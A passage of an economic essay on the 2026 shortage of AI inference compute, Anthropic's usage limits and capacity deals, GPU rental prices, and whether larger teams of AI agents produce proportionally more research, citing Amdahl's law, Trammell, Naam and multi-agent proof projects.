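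Meta is harder to classify. Before it announced budgets, money didn't limit employees' token use, and neither did a shortage of useful work, because the leaderboard rewarded useless work. The budgets could therefore cut token use considerably while hardly reducing useful work. Most Apple staff seem to have had too little suitable work to use their full allowance, or not to have been in the habit of delegating it.

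Some employers have decided that certain jobs don't need agents. Goldman Sachs reviewed productivity and risk in October, then withdrew Claude Code from most of its bankers and traders and kept it mainly for its roughly 12,000 engineers. Amazon told its software engineers that it is "a finding, not a failing" when a piece of work gains nothing from current AI tools.

Chips still affect all these companies through token prices and the usage limits that AI developers impose on customers. A budget is partly a compute limit, since more chips could make agент-hours cheaper, and the same $1,500 would then buy more of them. But list prices also include the developer's profit, so a company using up its budget doesn't show that chips have run out.

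How a company organises its work also matters. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 19% of weekly users at the heaviest-using firms use "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents, compared with 3% at typical firms. Agents that lack a company's data and instructions can't do much of its work, however many chips are available. But the comparison doesn't show that adopting such features causes heavier use, and OpenAI has an interest in persuading typical firms to become heavy users.

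## The shortage of inference capacity in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran short of chips to serve its customers. Its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Gergely reports in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that Dario Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to 80-fold. The 80-fold figure is presumably an annual rate, since revenue had more than tripled in about 14 weeks, and a year at that pace would multiply it roughly 90-fold.

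### Limits at peak hours

Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and get an allowance for each five-hour session, plus a weekly one. On 26 March an Anthropic engineer announced that subscribers would use up their session allowance faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, when the working days of Europe and the United States overlap. Weekly allowances stayed the same. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports the engineer's estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. The change affected subscribers to the $20 Pro plan most, while only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan noticed a significant difference, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

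Anthropic cut only the peak allowance because jobs moved to the evening can run on chips that would otherwise be idle. It had already tried to encourage this shift with a promotion from 13 to 28 March, which doubled the five-hour allowance outside peak hours and didn't count the extra use towards the weekly limit (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026).

These measures weren't enough. The Deep View (2026) reports that outages took Claude below 99% uptime, which would mean more than seven hours offline over a full month. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes heavy users who used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, such as the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

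### Did the shortage make Claude worse?

Many users complained that Claude Code was making more mistakes, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening it to reduce the load on its chips. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* instead attributed the mistakes to three engineering changes. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each change on that load.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Load on the chips |
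|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Lower, with fewer tokens per task |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that repeated the deletion every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Higher, because requests lost cached text |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | Lower, with fewer output tokens |

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models and that it made the first two changes to reduce delays. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls the changes "flubbed attempts to free up computing capacity". The evidence fits either motive, because a model that reasons less answers sooner and also uses fewer chips.

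A long coding request that loses its whole cache can need more than twenty times as much arithmetic as one that keeps it, so the bug, at least, can't have been a way to save chips. It probably wasted capacity when Anthropic had little to spare. Anthropic believes the lost caches explain why some users' allowances ran out early.

Anthropic admitted to the shortage, telling Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). OpenAI's revenue chief had already claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute.

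### The SpaceX agreement

On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The agreement gave Anthropic over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, stopped reducing them at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised limits for API customers.

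New data centres take far longer. In the same announcement, Anthropic listed a 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom that would only begin to come online in 2027. Colossus 1 was available quickly because xAI had too few users to fill it. The Colossus 1 agreement therefore moved a large block of existing chips to Anthropic, which had more demand than it could serve, without adding to the world's stock.

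Anthropic paid heavily for the speed. PitchBook (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under a deal that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Spread over 220,000 GPUs, this is about $7.80 per GPU-hour, though the true figure is lower if the fee also covers the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents. In March, one-year contracts for an H100, one of the older chips at the site, cost $2.35 an hour.

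### From May to December

The extra capacity didn't end the shortage, because demand kept growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and about $65 billion by October. The company raised Claude Code's weekly limits by another 25% from 14 September (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026). But in October it was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

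At the end of October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan but kept the weekly one. Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026) adds that subscribers to the $100 plan can spend only half their weekly allowance on Fable, the company's largest generally available model family. In November, a US judge let key claims go ahead in a lawsuit over advertisements that promised a vague "5x or 20x more usage", according to Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026).

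Businesses were still hitting limits late in the year. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these companies may have bought too small a plan, which could happen even with plentiful chips. The gap between Claude and its rivals is better evidence of a shortage specific to Anthropic, though Claude's customers may use it more heavily.

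### Ways to ration, and who bears the cost

A company short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers or buy dearer capacity elsewhere, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic did some of each, and it had several ways to limit usage:

| Method | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Smaller allowances at peak hours | Subscribers who have to work at busy times |
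| Higher prices | Charging businesses by consumption | Heavy users, especially those with low-value tasks |
| Slower service | Priority at busy times for the $100 and $200 plans | Free and $20 users |
| Smaller models or less reasoning | Lower default effort | People with hard tasks, who may not know why the results got worse |
| Restricted releases | Mythos offered only to selected large firms | Everyone else who wanted it |
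| Off-peak discounts | Doubled allowances in March | Nobody directly, but people who can't move their work gain nothing |

The Mythos example is uncertain evidence of a shortage. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the model's ability to find security flaws. The suspicion that the company also lacked the chips for a wide release rests mainly on the model's size.

Flat-rate plans make rationing almost unavoidable. AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that serving someone who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which is not true of email. Heim thought companies preferred limits to price rises so that everybody could have some access, but he expected prices to rise eventually.

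The choice between higher prices and quotas affects how much work the chips do. With higher prices, chip time goes to the customers who expect to earn most from it. Quotas may stop an agent halfway through a valuable job while another subscriber uses the same chips for something trivial. Anthropic moved towards rationing by price for its business customers, and one analyst estimated that the change could triple heavy users' bills.

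Developers also ration compute among their own projects. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding agent Codex was growing to four million users a week. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Moving a tenth of the total from research to customers would have raised serving capacity by at least 30%. The limits on customers therefore resulted partly from a decision to protect research, which a developer can't cut for long without falling behind its rivals.

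### How fast demand is growing

In May, Epoch AI tried to measure the wider shortage and found that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. The research group Exponential View put the total for all providers, including input tokens, at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

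Epoch AI also estimated how much programmers might use. There are about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Epoch AI multiplied this by the use it inferred from Meta's token count and from the $300 a day that Apple allowed some engineers:

| Basis for each programmer's use | Output tokens a day | Total output tokens per second |
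|---|---|---|
| Meta's average | 1 million | 160 million |
| Apple's limit, at Claude Opus 4.7's prices | 5 million | 820 million |
| Apple's limit, at Kimi K2.6's prices | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounds the range to between 200 million and 4 billion. Both ends are probably higher than what today's programmers would want. Meta's staff ran agents just to climb a leaderboard, and few Apple engineers used their full allowance. However, daily use has probably spread since the 2025 survey.

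The estimate doesn't show that programmers had already run out of chips. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second, assuming 25,000 input tokens per request when it converted Meta's figures. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand starting at 4 billion tokens a second would overtake that supply in four or five months, but demand starting at 200 million would take more than three years. Longer contexts or use by anyone other than programmers would bring both dates forward.

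The tenfold growth rate is also weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because it counts tokens that providers had enough capacity to process. Their hardware grew much more slowly, so they presumably made up the difference with smaller models, better software, more caching and chips that had been idle. Counting improvements in models and software, the world's capacity for tasks of a fixed difficulty also grows about tenfold a year. Demand would then outrun supply mainly for the largest models, whose users don't take these savings. Epoch AI similarly expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models and leave the largest ones for work, such as coding, that justifies a high price.

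#### Why agents' token counts overstate their work

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, separates its traffic by whether a person or an agent seems to be in control. In August, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, on a seven-day average, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. The two had been level in February, but agents' use had since grown 14-fold and people's 2.8-fold.

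More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from a cache. The count includes an agent's history every time the agent resends it. At the median request size in SemiAnalysis's Claude Code recordings, a session of 100 requests would count as 14 million tokens, although the agent would have written only 44,000.

Without cached tokens, agents' use on OpenRouter falls to at most 1.1 trillion tokens, less than the total for people. Some of the people's tokens are cached too, so this doesn't prove that agents use fewer new tokens. If each cached token counts as a tenth of a new one, as in some developers' pricing, the agents' total is about 1.7 trillion. Agents' fivefold lead therefore almost disappears when use is measured by computation, though cached text still takes up scarce memory.

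The data have other weaknesses. OpenRouter guesses who is in control from signals such as the number of tool calls and the time between requests, and it puts unclear cases in a "mixed" category that has also grown quickly. The figures cover only one platform, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that publicised them, is an investor in OpenRouter.

### Rental prices as a test of scarcity

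Rental prices are a more direct test of a shortage. A chip normally loses value as better ones appear, so if the rent on an old model rises, customers must be short of alternatives. According to an analysis summarised by Willison (2024), the rent on an H100 fell from $8 an hour during an earlier shortage to $2 by October 2024, partly because companies resold capacity they had reserved but didn't need.

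SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts, which SemiAnalysis considers the most sensitive sign of a tight market. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reports short-term B200 prices from an index by the data firm Ornn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives both the prices customers paid to rent H100s in October and the prices sellers advertised.

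| Date | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 (one-year contract) | |
| March 2026 | $2.35 (one-year contract) | $2.31 (short-term) |
| Late April 2026 | | $4.95 (short-term) |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 (paid), $3.53 (advertised) | |
| Late November 2026 | | $9.52 (implied price) |

These figures come from different indices, so the changes between rows are only approximate. On Ornn's data alone, rents rose between January and October by about 120% for a B200, 160% for an H200 and 35% for an H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Because prices are so hard to compare, S&P Global Energy has started publishing daily GPU rental prices with fixed definitions, as it does for electricity and gas.

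The indices give different dates for the start of the shortage. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices rose from late 2025 and that almost no capacity was left by March. But in Ornn's data, H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter and recovered only in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). SemiAnalysis argues that contract prices are the better guide because contracts account for most rentals by value, while on-demand providers often sell out without changing their prices.

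Demand for AI caused only part of the increase. Memory became so expensive in early 2026 that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Their customers then competed for the chips already running. This is still a shortage of chips, but cheaper memory would help to relieve it.

The shortage showed its first signs of easing in November, when SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10%, as IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports. In the same article, Musk says that prices are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networks. If he is right, the largest developers face a tighter market than the average suggests. Musk had a stake in these prices, because he was looking for GB300s to rent.

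### The case for a glut

By late 2026, many investors feared that companies were building too much. Large cloud companies and smaller firms specialising in AI chip rental will have spent $2 trillion on capital investment by the end of the year, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. If those assets last six years, they lose about $330 billion of value a year, more than three times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in October. This comparison overstates the shortfall, because buildings last longer than chips and much of the spending supports advertising and ordinary cloud services, but it still shows why revenue has to keep growing quickly.

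Anthropic faces the same problem. Its share-sale documents list about $895 billion of compute commitments, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months. That $70 billion is slightly more than its annualised revenue in October.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in November that several chipmakers were planning production for the same few customers, and that their combined plans exceeded what those customers would buy. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* also reports his view that supply still lags demand in the short term. Both can be true because a shortage encourages companies to order more than they need, and the orders arrive years later, when demand may have changed.

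Share prices fell sharply in the autumn, especially for the specialist rental firms. IREN lost 42% in a month, and CoreWeave was down by a third for the year. The falls reflect doubts about debt and future returns. They don't show that chips were standing idle, because rents were still rising when the sell-off began. They could prolong the shortage by making new data centres harder to finance. Patience notes that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract because its supplier, Lambda, missed a lease deadline, and that another supplier, Nscale, has yet to find financing for up to $44.6 billion of capacity.

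Anthropic can still raise money. Its November share sale brought in about $81 billion, more than its compute commitments for the next year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

### A lasting limit or a delay in building

The spring shortage was mostly a delay in getting capacity. Anthropic had planned for an eighth of the growth it got, and it relaxed its usage limits as soon as it found a data centre to rent that somebody else wasn't using. If the world had reached a physical limit on chips, there would have been no spare capacity to rent.

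Spare chips are now harder to find. In December, Musk said that SpaceX "desperately" wanted to rent chips to run its own model, Grok, seven months after the company had handed Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Rents for some chips had roughly doubled while the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year. This evidence suggests that compute limited the supply of AI labour in 2026, at the prices customers were paying and for the largest models, but not that the limit is permanent. The shortage persisted because demand grew faster than companies could build, and it would end if demand slowed for a year or two while construction continued. Bank of America forecast in April that demand would exceed supply until 2029 (cited in Tunguz, 2026), but forecasts of demand have little value when a leading developer can misjudge its own growth eightfold.

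Much of Anthropic's planned capacity is far off. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, count $213.8 billion of commitments that can end early or that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. Until then it relies partly on SpaceX, whose two agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and take back the chips by early April, before most of the replacements exist.

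## Whether more agents produce proportionally more work

A company with enough chips to run a hundred times as many agents gets a hundred times as much work done only if the work divides into enough separate pieces. A software firm with 10,000 unrelated bugs can give one to each agent. A firm with a single hard problem has to break it up, keep the agents from repeating each other's work, and fit the results together. The formula makes effective labour proportional to agent-hours, which is much more accurate for the unrelated bugs than for the single problem.

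### Amdahl's law and the parallel-work exponent

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes a job that only partly splits. If $N$ agents can share a fraction $p$ of the job equally, and one agent has to do the rest in sequence, the job finishes sooner by a factor of:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be split among agents. A hundred agents would finish that part in 57 minutes, but the other five hours would remain, so the job would take 5.95 hours, a 16.8-fold speedup. Even a million agents couldn't bring it below five hours, so the speedup can't exceed 20-fold.

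We can also use the law to calculate the minimum share of the work that could be divided among agents from a measured speedup. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 4.5 times lower latency when it ran sub-agents in parallel. For a gain of that size, at least 78% of the work must have been divisible, however many sub-agents took part.

The parts of a research project can rarely be listed, so economists often use a looser rule in which output grows as $N^\lambda$, where $N$ is the number of agents. If $\lambda$ is 1, output is proportional to the number of agents. If $\lambda$ is below 1, each extra agent adds less than the one before, for example because it repeats another agent's work.

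| Rule | Gain from 100 agents | Gain from 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl, 50% of the job splits | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Amdahl, 95% splits | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Amdahl, 99% splits | 50 | 99 |
| $N^{0.2}$ | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| $N^{0.6}$ | 15.8 | 251 |
| $N^{0.8}$ | 40 | 1,585 |

At 100 agents, the job that is 95% parallel and the exponent of 0.6 give almost the same gain. At 10,000 agents, the exponent gives more than twelve times as much, so a test with a small team is a poor guide to how a large one will perform.

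### Trammell's argument about parallel research

In standard growth models, the power law holds for any number of researchers, so each doubling of their number speeds up progress by the same proportion. Phil Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold for the enormous numbers of researchers that AI would make possible.

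Building a second identical factory doubles output, but a research team that only repeats another team's work discovers nothing new. Extra researchers help only if somebody can give them different useful tasks and combine what they find.

His example is a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. No matter how many engineers join today, productivity won't have doubled ten minutes later, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and includes software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model, whichever is scarcer sets the useful amount of research:

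$$\text{useful research input} = \min(R,\ P)$$

Here $R$ is the raw research input, such as researchers and equipment, and $P$ is how much of it can be used at once with today's tools. If the two start out equal, and $R$ then grows 100-fold while $P$ grows tenfold, useful input grows only tenfold.

The outlook for self-improving AI then depends on how fast $P$ grows. If $P$ keeps pace with $R$, the usual forecasts of an intelligence explosion still hold. If $P$ grows more slowly than $R$ but faster than the technology being researched improves, progress explodes more slowly. If $P$ grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

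Trammell sees two obstacles in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain long chains of computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments in parallel but don't shorten any of them. Trying every possible setting of a model's weights at once isn't feasible either, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has $2^{10\ \text{trillion}}$ possible settings. The second obstacle is coordination, because a million researchers need a million plans that don't overlap and have to learn from each other's results.

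Agents should be much easier to coordinate than people because a new agent can start with the same context as the others and read all their logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

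None of this shows whether the ceiling lies at a thousand agents or a billion. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period matters because ideas also get harder to find as a project advances, and that slowdown could be mistaken for a failure of teamwork.

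### Naam's case against agent swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam reviews the evidence and concludes that extra agents solve many problems sooner but do much less to make harder problems solvable. He thinks the clearest results from larger teams show gains that are logarithmic or weaker. If gains are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so going from 100 to 1,000 agents helps no more than going from one to ten.

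Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far higher returns to added labour. Naam notes that in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, at a fixed level of software. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, so a hundredfold rise in labour would make software improve roughly 570 times as fast.

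Naam compares the rules at 100 agents and then extends them to a billion, a number ten million times as large. His unit in the larger comparison is each curve's gain from one to ten agents. The same unit gives these values for some simple rules:

| Rule | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at 1 billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 | 9 |
| $N^{0.5}$ | 4.2 | 14,600 |
| Proportional | 11 | 111 million |
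| Doubling gives 2.6 times | 25 | 110 billion |

The huge gap in the last column comes almost entirely from the choice of rule. At 100 agents, where experiments are practical, the logarithmic and proportional rules differ by a factor of less than six. Naam says he would like more data and expects to revise his conclusions. The billion-agent comparison is best read as showing how much the assumed rule matters.

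He also cites OpenAI's research staff, who used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is a poor test of parallel work because OpenAI's experiments need chips as well as agents, so a shortage of chips would hold down the number of experiments even if the agents worked together perfectly. The count also ignores whether the experiments got better. If the figures did measure parallel work, they would imply an exponent of about 0.1, and doubling the output would take about 1,000 times as many agents.

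In a more controlled study from NTT Research and Harvard, described in Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to work out the country. The game ended when at least 85% of the agents agreed for three rounds in a row, or when they ran out of steps. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming each other's guesses. According to destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, teams that mixed models outperformed teams that used only one, which fits Trammell's worry about a hundred Einsteins.

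The figure of 16 is specific to this game, where the agents have to reach agreement by talking. Much larger groups work well when the agents hardly need to agree on anything. OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research had thousands of agents examine data from mouse brain cells, with each agent studying one genetic change. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that the agents finished in 32 minutes, whereas the researchers estimate that examining the changes one by one by hand would take months to a year. Experts who didn't know which system had written which report preferred the group's reports to a single agent's 75% of the time. So the gain in speed was far larger than the gain in quality, which was moderate, much as Naam would expect. But speed on work that can be split up is a large part of what matters when estimating the supply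 of labour.

### Large proofs

The most impressive results from teams of agents are in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995. Dozens of agents took 11 days to rewrite a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. They wrote about 6 billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

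Axiom Math, which trains its own models for mathematics, has used agents in parallel on an even longer text. The agents converted the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The project's results build on one another, so the agents had to keep all the connections between them intact. According to a member of Axiom's technical staff quoted in Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the agents found tasks for themselves within a loose hierarchy.

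Such work is unusually easy to divide among agents. The statement of an intermediate theorem specifies exactly what an agent has to prove, and another agent can use the statement in its own proof before anyone has proved it. Lean then checks each piece, so nobody has to read an agent's proof before relying on it, and one agent's mistake doesn't spread to the others. Unlike in the flag game, the agents don't need to reach a consensus. The work also needs almost none of the human checking that makes up most of the cost of many other tasks, although people still have to make sure that the main theorem and its definitions mean what they should.

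Even so, the Fermat project nearly failed because of poor coordination. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab at Columbia University. Prove2Me links all the statements in a single tree and tracks which depend on which, so agents can see what is ready to work on (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me is a clear example of Trammell's parallelisation technology.

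#### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Anthropic then repeated the proof with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens as before. The agents used only ordinary programming tools and a shared database, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them.

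The second run was about nine times as fast as the first. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large, which would imply an exponent of about 0.74. But the second team also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas (smaller supporting theorems) already proved in the first run. These advantages probably account for some of the speed-up, so the effect of team size alone may well be smaller.

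The larger team also seems to have spent a lot of time waiting. It used about 2 billion tokens over 28,700 agent-hours, or only 19 tokens per second for each agent, well below the 35 that Epoch AI sets as the minimum for a usable service. Agents may have been waiting for Lean to check their work or for something useful to do.

According to a timeline in the Russian report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), the last big obstacle to finishing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up database tables for assigning tasks and sharing notes. After 27 minutes, the team had proved three of the 60 statements. The lead put off 47 that looked too hard and assigned nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. About 750 helpers worked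 on Langlands–Tunnell, breaking it into 2,418 smaller tasks nested up to ten levels deep. They finished it 28.4 hours into the run, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

That is only about three tasks per helper, so another 750 helpers could have saved little time. When some tasks need the results of others, the job takes at least as long as the longest chain of such tasks. But breaking up the theorem let hundreds of agents work on a problem that one agent had given less than a 1% chance of being finished. Between September and November, the agents went from needing a specialised platform to building their own system from general tools. At least in formal mathematics, the number of agents that can usefully work together is rising quickly.

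Large teams of agents need ordinary computing resources as well as AI chips. Martin reports that when all the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

Large teams of agents can produce new mathematics as well as check existing proofs. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that in September about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that was 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for a person. Without a run by a smaller team for comparison, we can't tell how many of the agents were necessary.

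Better training could further raise the number of agents that can usefully work together. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other. The publication calls swarms of agents a possible new "scaling law" but adds that they may be prone to groupthink.

### Faster agents instead of more agents

Running each agent faster shortens the part of a job that can't be split, while adding agents does not. In the 100-hour example, going from 100 agents to 200 raises the gain by only 9%, from 16.8-fold to 18.3-fold. Making the original 100 agents 2.5 times as fast would raise it to 42-fold.

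Anthropic sells this option. Claude Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. However, a model that writes faster doesn't make its tools run faster. If half of the five sequential hours were spent waiting for programs to run, the faster model would cut the total to three and a half hours rather than two.

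Speed also uses up capacity that could have run more agents. In SemiAnalysis's tests of Kimi on a GB200 rack, raising the speed for each user from 50 to 74 tokens per second cut the rack's total output by almost half. The number of agents fell from 2,100 to about 740. The better choice depends on the exponent. If total work is the speed of each agent multiplied by $N^\lambda$, the faster setting wins when:

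$$\frac{74}{50} > \left(\frac{2{,}100}{740}\right)^{\lambda}, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda < 0.38$$

A provider fixing thousands of unrelated bugs should therefore run many slow agents, while a team working on one problem that can barely be divided should run fewer, faster ones. Fable's prices suggest a better trade-off for speed. If Anthropic charges twice as much for the faster setting because each token takes twice the chip time, the same chips can run a fifth as many agents at 2.5 times the speed, and the faster setting gets more work done whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.57. But the price also includes a profit margin, so the real trade-off could be better or worse.

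### Agents and experiments on the same chips

In AI research, unlike in most mathematics, an agent that proposes a better way to train models has to test it on the same kind of chip that runs the agent. When the supply of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

OpenAI's survey of its staff gives a rough idea of the balance. The answers implied that a small percentage increase in compute was worth about 1.4 times as much as the same increase in headcount. Suppose agents could replace the people completely, all the compute went to experiments, and doubling both agents and experiments doubled research output. Then:

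$$\text{research output} \propto \text{agents}^{0.42} \times \text{experiments}^{0.58}$$

With experiments fixed, a hundredfold increase in agents would raise output about sevenfold. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the survey asked about losing 30 or 40% of a resource, not about multiplying it by 100. If every idea needs an experiment of a certain size and all the chips are already busy, extra agents help only by providing better ideas to choose from. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* is closer to this view, so it allocates far more compute to experiments than to automated researchers.

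#### Whether compute stops self-acceleration

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that better algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the cycle speeds up only if the extra research more than makes up for the added difficulty.

Trammell explains how economists estimate the strength of this cycle from history, by comparing the growth of algorithm quality with the growth of research inputs. If, to use invented numbers, algorithms became three times as good while the inputs doubled, the strength would be $\ln 3 / \ln 2 \approx 1.58$. Anything above 1 means progress accelerates once better algorithms multiply all the research inputs.

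But better algorithms don't create chips. If they multiply only the number of agents, the exponent of 0.42 applies, and the strength falls to $0.42 \times 1.58 \approx 0.66$. Each round of improvement then produces a smaller one, and progress slows unless the company keeps adding chips. This is the main argument that compute limits self-acceleration.

The reply is that better algorithms stretch the chips used for experiments as well. If a new method trains a model of the same quality with half the compute, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. If all of the improvement carried over to experiments, the strength would return to 1.58. If half of it did, in the sense that a fourfold better algorithm made experiments twice as cheap, the result would be:

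$$(0.42 + 0.5 \times 0.58) \times 1.58 \approx 1.12$$

That is just enough for acceleration, since the break-even carry-over in this example is about 37%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Most of the savings remain if researchers can trust small tests, but if they have to test a method at the scale of the newest model, the savings mostly disappear as developers train larger models. Smarter agents could also choose better experiments, which would help even without running more of them. Trammell mentions such improvements in research judgement as a separate source of progress that doesn't depend on having more agents.

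Naam thinks the real cycle is much weaker than any of these examples. He estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here. He called the calibration tentative, and it describes today's models, which still need people for much of the research. An agent that could do all of the research might change the estimate considerably, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

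## Economic models in which labour runs on chips

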